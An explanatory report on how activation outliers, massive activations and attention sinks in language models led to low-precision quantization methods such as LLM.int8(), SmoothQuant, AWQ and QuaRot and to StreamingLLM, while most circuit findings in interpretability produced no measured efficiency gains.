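# Why activation outliers and attention sinks led to efficiency gains and circuit findings mostly did not

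## What are circuits, activation outliers and attention sinks?

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that do the predicting. Nobody designs the model's internal workings, so researchers have to discover them. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to do this, has been on circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out one behaviour. Other researchers, some of whom only wanted to run large models on less hardware, came across unusual numerical patterns. A few of a model's internal values are enormous, and a few tokens, usually including the first in the text, receive most of the attention while carrying almost no information.

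Engineers used activation outliers and attention sinks to make language models more efficient, first in the software that runs the models and later in the design of new ones. Most circuit findings led to no measured savings. Understanding why requires knowing the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the version that Meta's open Llama models use and that many later open models follow. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention block and a feed-forward block. No block overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

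$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so a very large number that an early block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative.

The "norm" in the formula is normalization. In Llama, it divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant, so every block uses the vector's direction, not its size. If one entry is far larger than the others, the division shrinks the others to almost nothing.

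A feed-forward block handles each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so through many heads working in parallel: GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still like to dissect, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For every token a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token *t* with the key of each token *j* up to and including *t*, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights:

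$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's output for token *t* is the average of the values, weighted by these *a*. Exponentials are positive and the weights for each token sum to one, so a head has no direct way to attend to nothing.

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights need and, on suitable hardware, can also speed up large multiplications.

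Longer texts also take more memory and time to process. A model generates one token at a time, and to avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at each step, it stores them in the KV cache. The cache holds a key and a value for every token in every layer, so it grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) notes that generation slows as the cache grows.

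### Circuits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the idea of a circuit to a research programme that Chris Olah and others began in 2020, after several years of work on image-recognition networks. The programme's premise was that a network consists of features humans can interpret, connected by algorithms humans can follow. Researchers soon applied the idea to language models.

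The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper treats the model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The paper studies how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads then steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last set copies the other name. The full circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads that take over the copying when the experimenters disable the usual ones.

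To test such a claim, Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside the circuit and checked whether what was left could still do the task. They knocked out a head by replacing its output with the average over similar sentences with unrelated names, which removes only the information that varies with the names. The circuit alone reproduced most of the model's performance on the task, but it failed the hardest of their tests.

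A more recent definition, in *Circuit Condensation* (2026), requires only that the subgraph be "sufficient to carry a particular behavior". This is weaker because several different subgraphs may each be sufficient, and the paper notes that the recovered circuit can change with the data and the estimation method. Under both definitions, a circuit is specific to one behaviour. The 26 heads, counted at the token positions where they matter, make up 1.1% of all head-position combinations in GPT-2 small. At most, the other 98.9% are unnecessary for sentences about Mary and John, and they may be essential for other sentences.

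### Outlier features and massive activations

The residual stream at one layer is like a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension of the token's vector. Each cell is one activation.

An outlier feature is a column with large values in many rows. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, count a column as an outlier feature if its values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values across the layers, all in the same six columns.

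*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as a single cell whose magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median of the table. In LLaMA2-7B these cells lie in columns 1415 and 2533, and only in the rows of the first token and of the first full stop or line break. For a short sentence, at most four of the table's roughly 40,000 cells are massive. The largest is near 2,000, while the median is about 0.2.

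The values also hardly change from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's predictions collapsed. When they set them to their average values instead, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lower being better) stayed at 5.47 on a standard test. So the model depends on these values, but only as constants. The kind of knockout used on the GPT-2 circuit replaces values with their averages, so it would leave these constants almost unchanged.

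Outlier features and massive activations are easy to confuse, and some papers do confuse them, because both involve extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions. But outlier features appear across many tokens, while massive activations occur at very few. Dettmers and colleagues describe outlier values up to 20 times those in other dimensions, whereas the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is 10,000 times the median. Part of that gap may come from where researchers measured. They found outlier features in the inputs to the attention and feed-forward computations, whereas massive activations are values in the residual stream itself.

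Using a slightly stricter form of the 2022 criteria, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which shared a dimension with a massive activation. These are only two models from one family, but they are enough to show that "outlier feature" and "massive activation" are not interchangeable terms.

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), on transformers that generate images, shows how the use of these terms has drifted. It places massive activations in a small set of "feature dimensions or tokens", groups them as "massive or outlier activations", and cites work on fixed dimensions that are extreme across all the patches of an image. By the definitions for language models, that last pattern looks much more like an outlier feature. The distinction matters in practice because treating a whole column differently is not the same remedy as handling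 two or three tokens.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little relevant information. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, stress that high attention alone does not make a token a sink, because the token may be informative. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

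LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, is one example. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first token receives 89% of the attention in one of the model's early blocks, averaged over all heads and all positions in the text.

Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term, attribute the effect to the softmax formula. The attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant to the current one, and the surplus can go to the first token because every later token can attend to it. The first token's meaning seems to matter little, since the model still attended heavily to the opening positions when they replaced the tokens there with line breaks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks can also form at punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the"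 and "of".

Massive activations also tend to occur in these places, so they are easy to confuse with sinks. A massive activation is a number in the residual stream, while a sink is a pattern in the attention weights. They often occur together, but one can occur without the other. In the experiment on LLaMA-3.2-1B, changing a single input value made the massive activations disappear, and the first token's share of attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, which is still nearly half of all attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that model designers can suppress either phenomenon without suppressing the other or making the model's predictions worse.

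### Efficiency and capability

In this report, an efficiency gain is a measured saving in memory, time or training compute at equal or nearly equal quality. For example, the 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory use of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 1.96. In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, perplexity stayed level with the full-precision originals. A server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards could hold at most a 66-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but the 8-bit method let it hold one with 175 billion.

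Methods differ in which resource they save. The same technique could slow down models below 6.7 billion parameters, because converting between formats takes time.

A capability gain is a model doing something new, or doing something better. The owner of that server can run a stronger model than before, but the model itself is no more capable. The distinction is harder to see in the streaming method of Xiao and colleagues, which keeps a few sink tokens in the cache and lets models run stably over 4 million tokens of text. The model still works only from the tokens in its cache, so the method doesn't give it a longer memory. Xiao and colleagues say explicitly that the method does not extend the context a model can use or improve its handling of long texts.

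A new architecture may count as both a quality improvement and an efficiency gain, because a design that predicts better with the same training compute could probably match the old quality with less. It counts as an efficiency gain here only if someone measured the saving.

### Why the question came up

In April 2023, AI safety researchers debated online whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research at all. Some worried that findings might speed up AI capabilities more than they helped with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve, and nobody can take back a published insight. One proposal was to show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and to publish the rest widely. Critics of secrecy answered that the field was young, needed newcomers, and had so far done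 little for capabilities.

An essay from the same spring, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, took a position between the two. It suggested that the field was probably not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But it argued that if the field succeeded on the scale that safety requires, researchers would stumble on such insights along the way, and that they should start working in private before that happened.

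Neither side had much evidence. The most cited case was H3, a new architecture that drew on research into one kind of attention head. Even *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which treated H3 as a warning, called it unlikely to shorten AI timelines much. Most of the argument concerned circuits and closely related work, yet *LLM.int8()* had by then been public for eight months and had halved the memory that large models need by examining what happens inside them.

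Potts (2025) made the comparison more openly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. An interpretability researcher, he was answering sceptics who say that the field does not improve models. He replied that the study of attention mechanisms, including outlier values and attention sinks, had led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He granted that the analyses behind these improvements may be "free-form" and "ad hoc", unlike the highly structured analyses most prominent in the field, but insisted that they still count as interpretability.

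Potts calls his piece a draft for discussion and gives examples but no measurements, so the size of the improvements has yet to be shown. His label is also debatable, since Dettmers and colleagues set out to compress models and studied the outliers because compression kept failing. If he is right to count such work, the looser kind of analysis has led to improvements where the stricter kind mostly has not, though whether the looseness helped is an open question.

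## How did activation outliers lead to low-precision inference?

Before 2022, engineers had tried 8-bit quantization mostly on language models with fewer than 350 million parameters, usually with some loss of quality. The same methods failed on models with billions of parameters. Researchers had already noticed a few dimensions with unusually large values in BERT, an older and much smaller model, but the failure on large models made those dimensions an urgent engineering problem.

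### Why one large value ruins the rounding

The most common way to round numbers to 8 bits is absmax quantization. It takes the largest magnitude in a set of numbers, divides it by 127 to get a step size, and replaces every number with the nearest whole multiple of that step:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|x|}{127}, \qquad \bar{x} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right)$$

For a token whose vector has only four entries, (0.5, −0.8, 1.2, 60), the 8-bit step is 60/127 = 0.47, so 0.5 becomes 0.47, −0.8 becomes −0.94 and 1.2 becomes 1.42. Two of the three ordinary values are wrong by 18%, while the 60 stays exact. Without the 60, the step would be 1.2/127 = 0.009, and −0.8 would become −0.803. With the 60 and only four bits, the integers run from −7 to 7, so the step grows to 60/7 = 8.6 and all three ordinary values become zero.

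Giving the outlier's column its own step size would solve the problem, but fast matrix multiplication doesn't allow it. Each output of a layer is a sum over the dimensions *j* of the token's vector:

$$y_{tk} = \sum_j x_{tj}\, w_{jk} \approx \Delta_t\, \Delta'_k \sum_j \bar{x}_{tj}\, \bar{w}_{jk}$$

The steps for token *t* and output *k* are outside the sum, so a graphics processor (GPU) can add up all the integers and then rescale once. A step that varied with *j* would have to be inside the sum, where it would interrupt the fast integer arithmetic with slower operations. Outlier features are extreme in fixed dimensions *j*, so giving those dimensions their own steps would cause this slowdown.

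*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) simulated the impractical remedy, a separate step for each column, to see how much it would help. OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, averaged 69.5% on four benchmarks at 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, its accuracy fell to 32.9% using one step per token, but was 69.4% using one step per column. The outlier columns therefore accounted for almost all of the damage, and engineers needed another way to deal with them.

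### Keeping a few columns at 16 bits

Dettmers and colleagues had published the first such method a few months earlier, in *LLM.int8()*. They looked for outlier features in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters, using three software frameworks so that a bug in one could not explain the results. They chose a cutoff of 6 because quantization stopped reducing quality once they treated every column containing a value of magnitude 6 or more as an outlier.

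Outlier features became more widespread and larger as models grew. In Meta's 2.7-billion-parameter model, they affected 52% of layers and 18% of token positions. In its 6.7-billion-parameter model, they affected all layers and about 75% of positions. The median magnitude of the most common outlier rose from 16 to 40 between those two models, and reached 58 in a 13-billion-parameter model.

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift in activation outliers between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the 6-billion-parameter model in their comparison is GPT-J, which another organisation, EleutherAI, trained with different software, so part of the jump may be due to who built the models rather than their size. When the researchers ordered the models by perplexity instead of size, the outliers grew smoothly, so the exact threshold is less certain than the trend.

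The trend was enough to explain why compression failed at scale. At full precision, the 13-billion-parameter model predicted text better than the 6.7-billion-parameter one, with a perplexity of 12.45 against 13.30. Plain absmax rounding to 8 bits reversed the order, raising the larger model's perplexity to 19.08 and the smaller model's to 14.59.

Engineers also could not delete the outlier columns, because the model's performance depended on having accurate values in them. Setting them to zero, at most seven columns in all, raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven randomly chosen columns raised it by about 0.1%.

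The solution was to split each matrix multiplication in two:

$$XW \approx \underbrace{\sum_{j \in O} X_j W_j}_{\text{16-bit}} + \underbrace{S \cdot \sum_{j \notin O} \bar{X}_j \bar{W}_j}_{\text{8-bit}}$$

*O* is the set of columns containing at least one value above the cutoff, and *S* converts the integer result back to floating point. The software identifies these columns while the model is running. More than 99.9% of the values are still multiplied in 8-bit, and in models of up to 13 billion parameters the split increases memory use by only about 0.1%.

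*LLM.int8()* also uses a separate step size for each row of activations and each column of weights, but nearly all of the improvement came from the split, which relies on knowledge of the outliers. On the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 16.48 with the finer steps alone. Adding the split lowered it to 12.45, the full-precision value, and using the split with coarser steps gave 12.46.

It did much less for speed, because separating the columns and combining the two results takes time. The method was 1.81 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic for a multiplication of the size found in a 175-billion-parameter model, but running all of BLOOM-176B on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs took 253 milliseconds per token, compared with 239 at 16 bits. The 8-bit version needed fewer GPUs, however, and took 247 milliseconds per token on three of them.

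### Moving the outliers into the weights

SmoothQuant avoids the split by shrinking the outlier columns before the model runs. Xiao and colleagues relied on a simple regularity: if a column is large for one token, it is large for nearly all of them. They could therefore divide each column *j* of the activations by a fixed number *s<sub>j</sub>* and multiply the matching weights by the same number:

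$$XW = \left(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\right)\left(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\right), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

The two changes cancel, so the output stays the same. The setting α controls how much of the quantization difficulty moves from the activations to the weights, and at α = 0.5 they share it equally.

In the example above, suppose the largest weight in every row of *W* is 0.5. For the fourth column, *s* is the square root of 60/0.5, or 10.95. The activation of 60 shrinks to 5.5 and the weight of 0.5 grows to 5.5. The whole vector becomes roughly (0.5, −0.63, 0.77, 5.5), and its step size falls from 0.47 to 0.043. The weights lose precision because their step size grows by the same factor of eleven, but this loss is usually tolerable because their values start out much more even.

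The parameter α controls how much of the activation outliers' scale is moved into the weights. With α at 1, all of it would move, and the weights would become hard to quantize instead. On OPT-175B, only values between about 0.4 and 0.6 worked well. GLM-130B, which has more outliers, needed 0.75.

The rescaling adds almost no computation at run time, because Xiao and colleagues could usually fold the division into the parameters of the preceding layer. They chose the factors once, from the activations on 512 random sentences, and used them for every later task. Fixed factors would fail if the outliers moved to different columns whenever the text changed.

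On OPT-175B, average accuracy over seven tasks was 66.9% at 16 bits, 35.5% with plain 8-bit rounding and 66.8% with the fastest version of SmoothQuant. Perplexity rose from 10.99 at 16 bits to 11.17 with SmoothQuant and 93,080 with plain rounding. SmoothQuant cut memory use by almost half and processed prompts up to 1.56 times as fast as 16-bit inference. The split in the earlier method, LLM.int8(), had made inference slower. On OPT-13B, a batch of short texts took 153 milliseconds at 16 bits, 237 with LLM.int8() and 112 with SmoothQuant.

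Xiao and colleagues also tried a model with 530 billion parameters. The 8-bit version ran on eight GPUs instead of sixteen, at similar speed and with the same average accuracy of 73.1%.

### Using outliers to decide which weights to protect

The next method shrinks only the weights and leaves the activations at 16 bits. This still makes the model faster when a single user runs it on a laptop or phone, because the slow part is fetching the weights from memory for each new token. Since the activations aren't rounded, outliers cause no rounding error here, but the outliers turned out to be useful for a different purpose.

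In *AWQ*, a paper from the same group at MIT, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that the weights in OPT-6.7B that most need accuracy are those that receive the largest activations. A common assumption was that the largest weights matter most. Rounding all the weights to 3 bits raised the model's perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits brought it down to 11.39 when they chose the channels that receive the largest activations. Choosing the channels with the largest weights barely helped (22.37), and choosing channels at random didn't help at all (24.23).

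Large activations amplify rounding errors in the weights because the model multiplies each weight, including its rounding error, by an activation. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.5. The formula in *AWQ* gives a 4-bit step of 0.5/8 = 0.0625, so rounding can shift a weight by up to about 0.03. That shift changes the output by less than 0.02 if the activation is 0.5, but by almost 2 if the activation is 60.

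Keeping some weights at 16 bits makes the software awkward and slow, as it did with LLM.int8(). So Lin and colleagues multiply the important weights by a factor *s* before rounding and divide the matching activations by *s*. If the group's largest weight doesn't change, the rounding step stays the same size, and the error that reaches the output shrinks by a factor of *s*. In the example, doubling the weight and halving the activation cuts the worst error from almost 2 to almost 1.

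Larger factors eventually increase the error, because a scaled-up weight can become the largest in its group and make the quantization step coarser for all the others. Scaling the important channels by a fixed factor of 2 gave OPT-6.7B a perplexity of 11.92, but a factor of 4 raised it to 12.36. AWQ therefore bases the factor on each channel's average activation and searches for the scaling strength that gives the smallest error. This lowered perplexity to 11.39, as good as keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits.

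AWQ (Lin et al.) uses the same algebra as SmoothQuant (Xiao et al.), but it scales weights up to make the important ones more accurate after rounding. SmoothQuant's scaling is meant to smooth the activations, although it makes the weights harder to round.

The benefit is smaller on newer models. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, this rises to 5.73 with plain rounding, 5.69 with GPTQ and 5.60 with AWQ. GPTQ is an earlier method that adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error. Plain rounding did so well partly because all three methods used a separate step size for every 128 weights. Low-precision weights would have been practical without any study of outliers, though somewhat less accurate.

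Lin and colleagues measured an average speedup of 3.2 to 3.3 times over a standard 16-bit implementation. Some of it came from their software, TinyChat, which also merges operations to save time, so not all of it is due to the outlier finding. The smaller weights also let the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 run on a single small computer with 64 gigabytes of memory.

### Rotating the outliers away

Rounding activations to 4 bits is much harder. When other researchers applied SmoothQuant to Llama-2-7B at that precision, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 83.12. *DFRot* (2024) points out that rescaling moves an outlier from the activations to the weights, and if the outlier is large enough, there is no good balance between the two.

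A rotation spreads the outlier over all the dimensions instead. The rotations in question use Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1 up to a constant factor. For four dimensions:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (0.5, −0.8, 1.2, 60) by this matrix gives (30.45, −28.75, −30.75, 30.05). The largest absolute value drops from 60 to about 31, and all four entries now have similar magnitudes.

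The improvement is small with only four dimensions, but a single value spread over *d* dimensions shrinks by a factor of √*d*. In a vector of 4,096 entries, typical for a model with about 7 billion parameters, the factor is 64, so the outlier of 60 contributes less than 1 to each entry. A rotation also preserves the length of the vector, so the ordinary values stay about the same size on average, and the outlier no longer stands out among them.

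*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) applied this to a whole model. Its rotation matrix *Q* satisfies *QQ*ᵀ = *I*, so multiplying by *Q* and then by *Q*ᵀ changes nothing. The method multiplies the weights that write to the residual stream by *Q* and the weights that read from it by *Q*ᵀ. The residual stream then holds rotated vectors throughout, and every block undoes the rotation as it reads them.

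The rotations still cancel despite the normalization between the two steps, because normalization divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. Llama's normalization also multiplies each dimension by a learned number, which would prevent the cancellation, so Ashkboos and colleagues first merge those numbers into the weights that follow.

Some rotations have to happen while the model is running. Inside a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function comes between the matrices, so the software rotates the values just before the last matrix. It also rotates queries and keys, which leaves their products unchanged and makes the KV cache easier to compress. These rotations add little computation because a Hadamard matrix's structure lets software multiply by it in far fewer steps than by an ordinary matrix of the same size.

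Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.10 with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, against 5.47 at 16 bits. For Llama-2-70B, perplexity was 3.79 at 4 bits and 3.32 at 16 bits. In tests on a single block of the larger model, prompt processing was up to 3.33 times as fast, and memory use during generation fell by a factor of 3.89.

How close this comes to equal quality depends on the model. Average accuracy on six tasks fell by about one percentage point for the largest Llama-2 model, from 77.07% to 75.98%, but by more than four for the smallest, from 69.82% to 65.64%. The loss almost disappeared at 8 bits.

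QuaRot's 8-bit method relies on a few dimensions holding most of the magnitude, but it doesn't need to identify those dimensions. LLM.int8() has to identify the outlier columns, and SmoothQuant has to measure them on sample texts. QuaRot rotated Llama-2-7B at random, rounded everything to 8 bits without using any sample text, and reached a perplexity of 5.50.

Fitting the rotation to the model can work better than choosing it at random. According to *DFRot*, QuIP, a method for compressing only weights, was the first to use rotations, and QuaRot extended them to activations. SpinQuant, also from 2024, then replaced the random rotation with one optimized for the model, which significantly improved results on a range of datasets. The optimizer searches only over rotations, so the model's output before rounding stays the same.

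SmoothQuant, AWQ, QuaRot and SpinQuant all begin with a function-preserving rewrite, which changes a model's weights or coordinates without changing its output in exact arithmetic. Any loss of quality comes from the rounding that follows. LLM.int8() instead leaves the model as it is and changes the precision of particular columns.

### Massive activations and prefix tokens

All of these methods target columns that are large for many tokens. The massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues described in 2024 occur at only a few tokens, and the model uses them only as constants. Engineers have to preserve these values, but they can do so differently, by computing them in advance.

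Massive activations do little harm to other tokens if every token has its own step size, but computing those step sizes while the model runs takes time. For OPT-13B, SmoothQuant took 125 milliseconds with a step size for each token and 112 with a single step size fixed in advance. A single step size must be large enough to cover the largest value in any token, so one massive activation at the start of a text can make the rounding too coarse for every token after it.

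Prefix methods deal with this by putting a few fixed tokens at the beginning of every text, so that the massive activations occur there. Since no token attends to later ones, the keys and values of the prefix never change, so engineers can compute them once at high precision and keep them in the KV cache. The remaining tokens contain no massive activations and can share one step size. PrefixQuant, published in 2024, takes this approach. The prefix slightly changes the model's input, so this isn't a function-preserving rewrite.

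### How large are the outliers in current models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from OPT, BLOOM and Llama models released between 2022 and 2024. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checked whether newer models still have such extreme values by running 24 model versions from eight families on the same 5,000 texts and recording the largest activation anywhere in each.

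By the 2024 definition, 20 of the 24 models still have massive activations. The largest was 696,320, in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is more than ten times the biggest number that the ordinary 16-bit floating-point format can hold. In a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the maximum was 132.

Within a family, larger models usually have larger maximum activations, but the family matters more than size. At similar sizes, the maxima rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks, had much lower maxima. A Qwen3 model of this type reached 1,512, compared with 35,328 for a conventional one of similar size. Chen and colleagues had only two such pairs to compare and caution that the paired models may also differ in training.

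They also rounded the activations of eight models to 8 bits at the layer with the largest peak, using one step size for the whole layer. The signal was about 800 times as strong as the rounding error in the smallest Qwen3.5, but only 10 to 25 times as strong in most of the models with medium or high peaks. Cutting off the top 0.1% of values, a common way to get a smaller step size, made the error in those models almost as strong as the signal. This would be expected if the few values cut off contain most of the signal's strength, and it fits the earlier finding that models need these values.

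This test is harsher than real low-precision inference. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, which SmoothQuant and QuaRot leave at 16 bits. Normalization scales each vector to a standard length before it reaches a low-precision multiplication. Before the learned scaling is applied, no entry in a normalized vector of 4,096 entries can exceed 64, whether the original peak was 2,000 or 700,000. The input to the feed-forward matrix that produces the peak is not normalized this way, which may be why QUIK, a 4-bit method from 2023, kept that matrix at 8 bits.

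New designs can also make outliers worse. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, studied models in which each layer takes a learned mixture of all earlier layers' outputs instead of their sum. When they converted a small Llama model to this design, its largest activations rose from below 5 to as much as 28. They then gave the model an explicit way to ignore both tokens and layers, which cut both the largest activations and 8-bit perplexity by an average of 82% across three converted models. These reductions are relative to the same design without the fix, which must have been close to unusable at 8 bits for perplexity to fall so far, so they don't show an advantage over an ordinary transformer.

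### Four-bit formats and training

At 4 bits, engineers often combine these methods with smaller groups, where each short run of numbers gets its own step size. An outlier then makes rounding coarser only within its own group. If the example vector is split into two groups, (0.5, −0.8) and (1.2, 60), the 4-bit steps are 0.11 and 8.6. The 1.2 still rounds to zero, but 0.5 becomes 0.46 and −0.8 is unchanged.

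Groups and rotations work well together. For Llama-2-7B, QuaRot's perplexity fell from 6.10 without groups to 5.93 with groups of 128 and 5.88 with groups of 64. Smaller groups need more memory for the step sizes and more complicated software, which limits how small engineers can make them.

Newer chips, starting with Nvidia's B200, can also calculate directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers. Ashkboos and colleagues argued in 2024 that 4-bit integers with rotation could give similar speedups and would be much cheaper to build into hardware.

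Training a model at low precision is harder than running a finished one at low precision. Keeping some columns at higher precision had worked well for finished models, but it wasn't enough in early training experiments by Dettmers and colleagues. Their model with 209 million parameters reached a perplexity of 16.74 when they trained it at full precision. When they trained the attention computation in 8 bits as well as the other layers, perplexity rose to 24.33 with 2% of the columns kept at higher precision, and to 20.00 with 5%.

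Measurements made in advance are also less useful during training, because the activations keep changing. Across intermediate versions of the Ling-mini model, Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. A fixed rotation needs no such measurements. Xi and colleagues had already used one in 2023 to train transformers with 4-bit integers, applying a Hadamard matrix in every linear layer. Chen and colleagues note that developers who train models in 8-bit floating point, as DeepSeek did for V3, build similar protections against outliers into training.

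### Which software uses these methods?

The methods reached practical software quickly. Dettmers and colleagues released theirs in 2022 in an open library, bitsandbytes, and connected it to Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running open models. Anyone could then load a compatible model in 8 bits. Xiao and colleagues built SmoothQuant into FasterTransformer, Nvidia's software for serving models at high speed.

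By its developers' account, AWQ spread furthest. By 2024 they listed its adopters as including Hugging Face Transformers, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Intel's Neural Compressor, the open serving systems vLLM and LMDeploy, and cloud services from Google and Amazon. Library support means that engineers outside the original research group thought the method worth maintaining, though it doesn't show how many people use it.

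## How did attention sinks lead to streaming inference and to new parameters in released models?

Rounding reduces the memory each number in the KV cache takes, but the cache still grows with every token, so a chatbot that ran continuously would eventually run out of memory. At 16 bits, Llama-2-7B stores about half a megabyte of keys and values per token, so a text of 4 million tokens would need about 2 terabytes.

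A simple remedy is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of, say, the last 1,024 tokens and deletes the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Memory use and time per token then stop growing. But once the text is longer than the window, the software deletes the first token's keys and values, and the model starts to produce nonsense.

Xiao and colleagues measured the failure in 2023 on a book of 65,000 tokens. With a window of the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158, meaning its predictions were about as uncertain as a random choice among five thousand tokens. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40.

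### Why deleting the first token does so much damage

Attention weights are exponentials divided by their sum, so removing a large exponential from the sum makes every other weight larger. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention, roughly the average in one early block of LLaMA-3.2-1B. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Without the first token, their weights must sum to one, so each grows tenfold:

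$$a'_{tj} = \frac{a_{tj}}{1 - a_{t1}} = \frac{a_{tj}}{0.1} = 10\,a_{tj}$$

After the first token is dropped from the cache, a token that had 2% of the attention might have 20%. If the first token's value vector was close to zero, the head's output also becomes about ten times as large. In Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer above the bottom two attend heavily to the first token, so the change affects almost every layer. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

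Deleting the initial tokens degraded some models much less than it did Llama-2. In a test on 400,000 tokens of books with a 2,048-token cache, it raised MPT-7B's perplexity from 15 to 460, but Falcon-7B's only from 12.1 to 17.9.

When Xiao and colleagues replaced the book's first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens, so the damage doesn't come from losing those particular words.

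### How StreamingLLM works

Xiao and colleagues used this finding to build StreamingLLM, a method that works on trained models without retraining. The cache keeps the first four tokens permanently and fills the remaining space with the most recent ones. When the cache is full, the software deletes the oldest of the recent tokens.

The software also has to renumber the tokens. Llama and many other models encode positions by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens. (This is unrelated to the rotations that spread out activation outliers.) After a million tokens, the distance to the first token would be far greater than any in training. StreamingLLM therefore counts positions within the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is working on token 9, these eight tokens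 get positions 0 to 7. The software stores the keys unrotated and rotates them at each step, because a token's position in the cache changes as the software drops older ones.

The choice of four initial tokens came from an experiment that varied how many were kept. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Four is therefore a safe default, though one was enough for Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B.

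Xiao and colleagues suspected that models use several tokens as attention sinks instead of one because their training texts had no consistent first token. Llama-2's developers put a start marker before each paragraph but then cut the text into training chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

### Speed, memory and recall

A cache of 2,048 tokens takes up about one gigabyte in Llama-2-7B, however long the text becomes. The speedup is harder to interpret because it is measured against a slow baseline. Xiao and colleagues report that StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as a sliding window with re-computation, which rebuilds the keys and values of all the recent tokens each time the model generates a new one. Rebuilding preserves quality, probably because the oldest token in the window becomes the first token of a new text and can act as a sink. But its time per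 token grows with the square of the window's length, while StreamingLLM's grows linearly.

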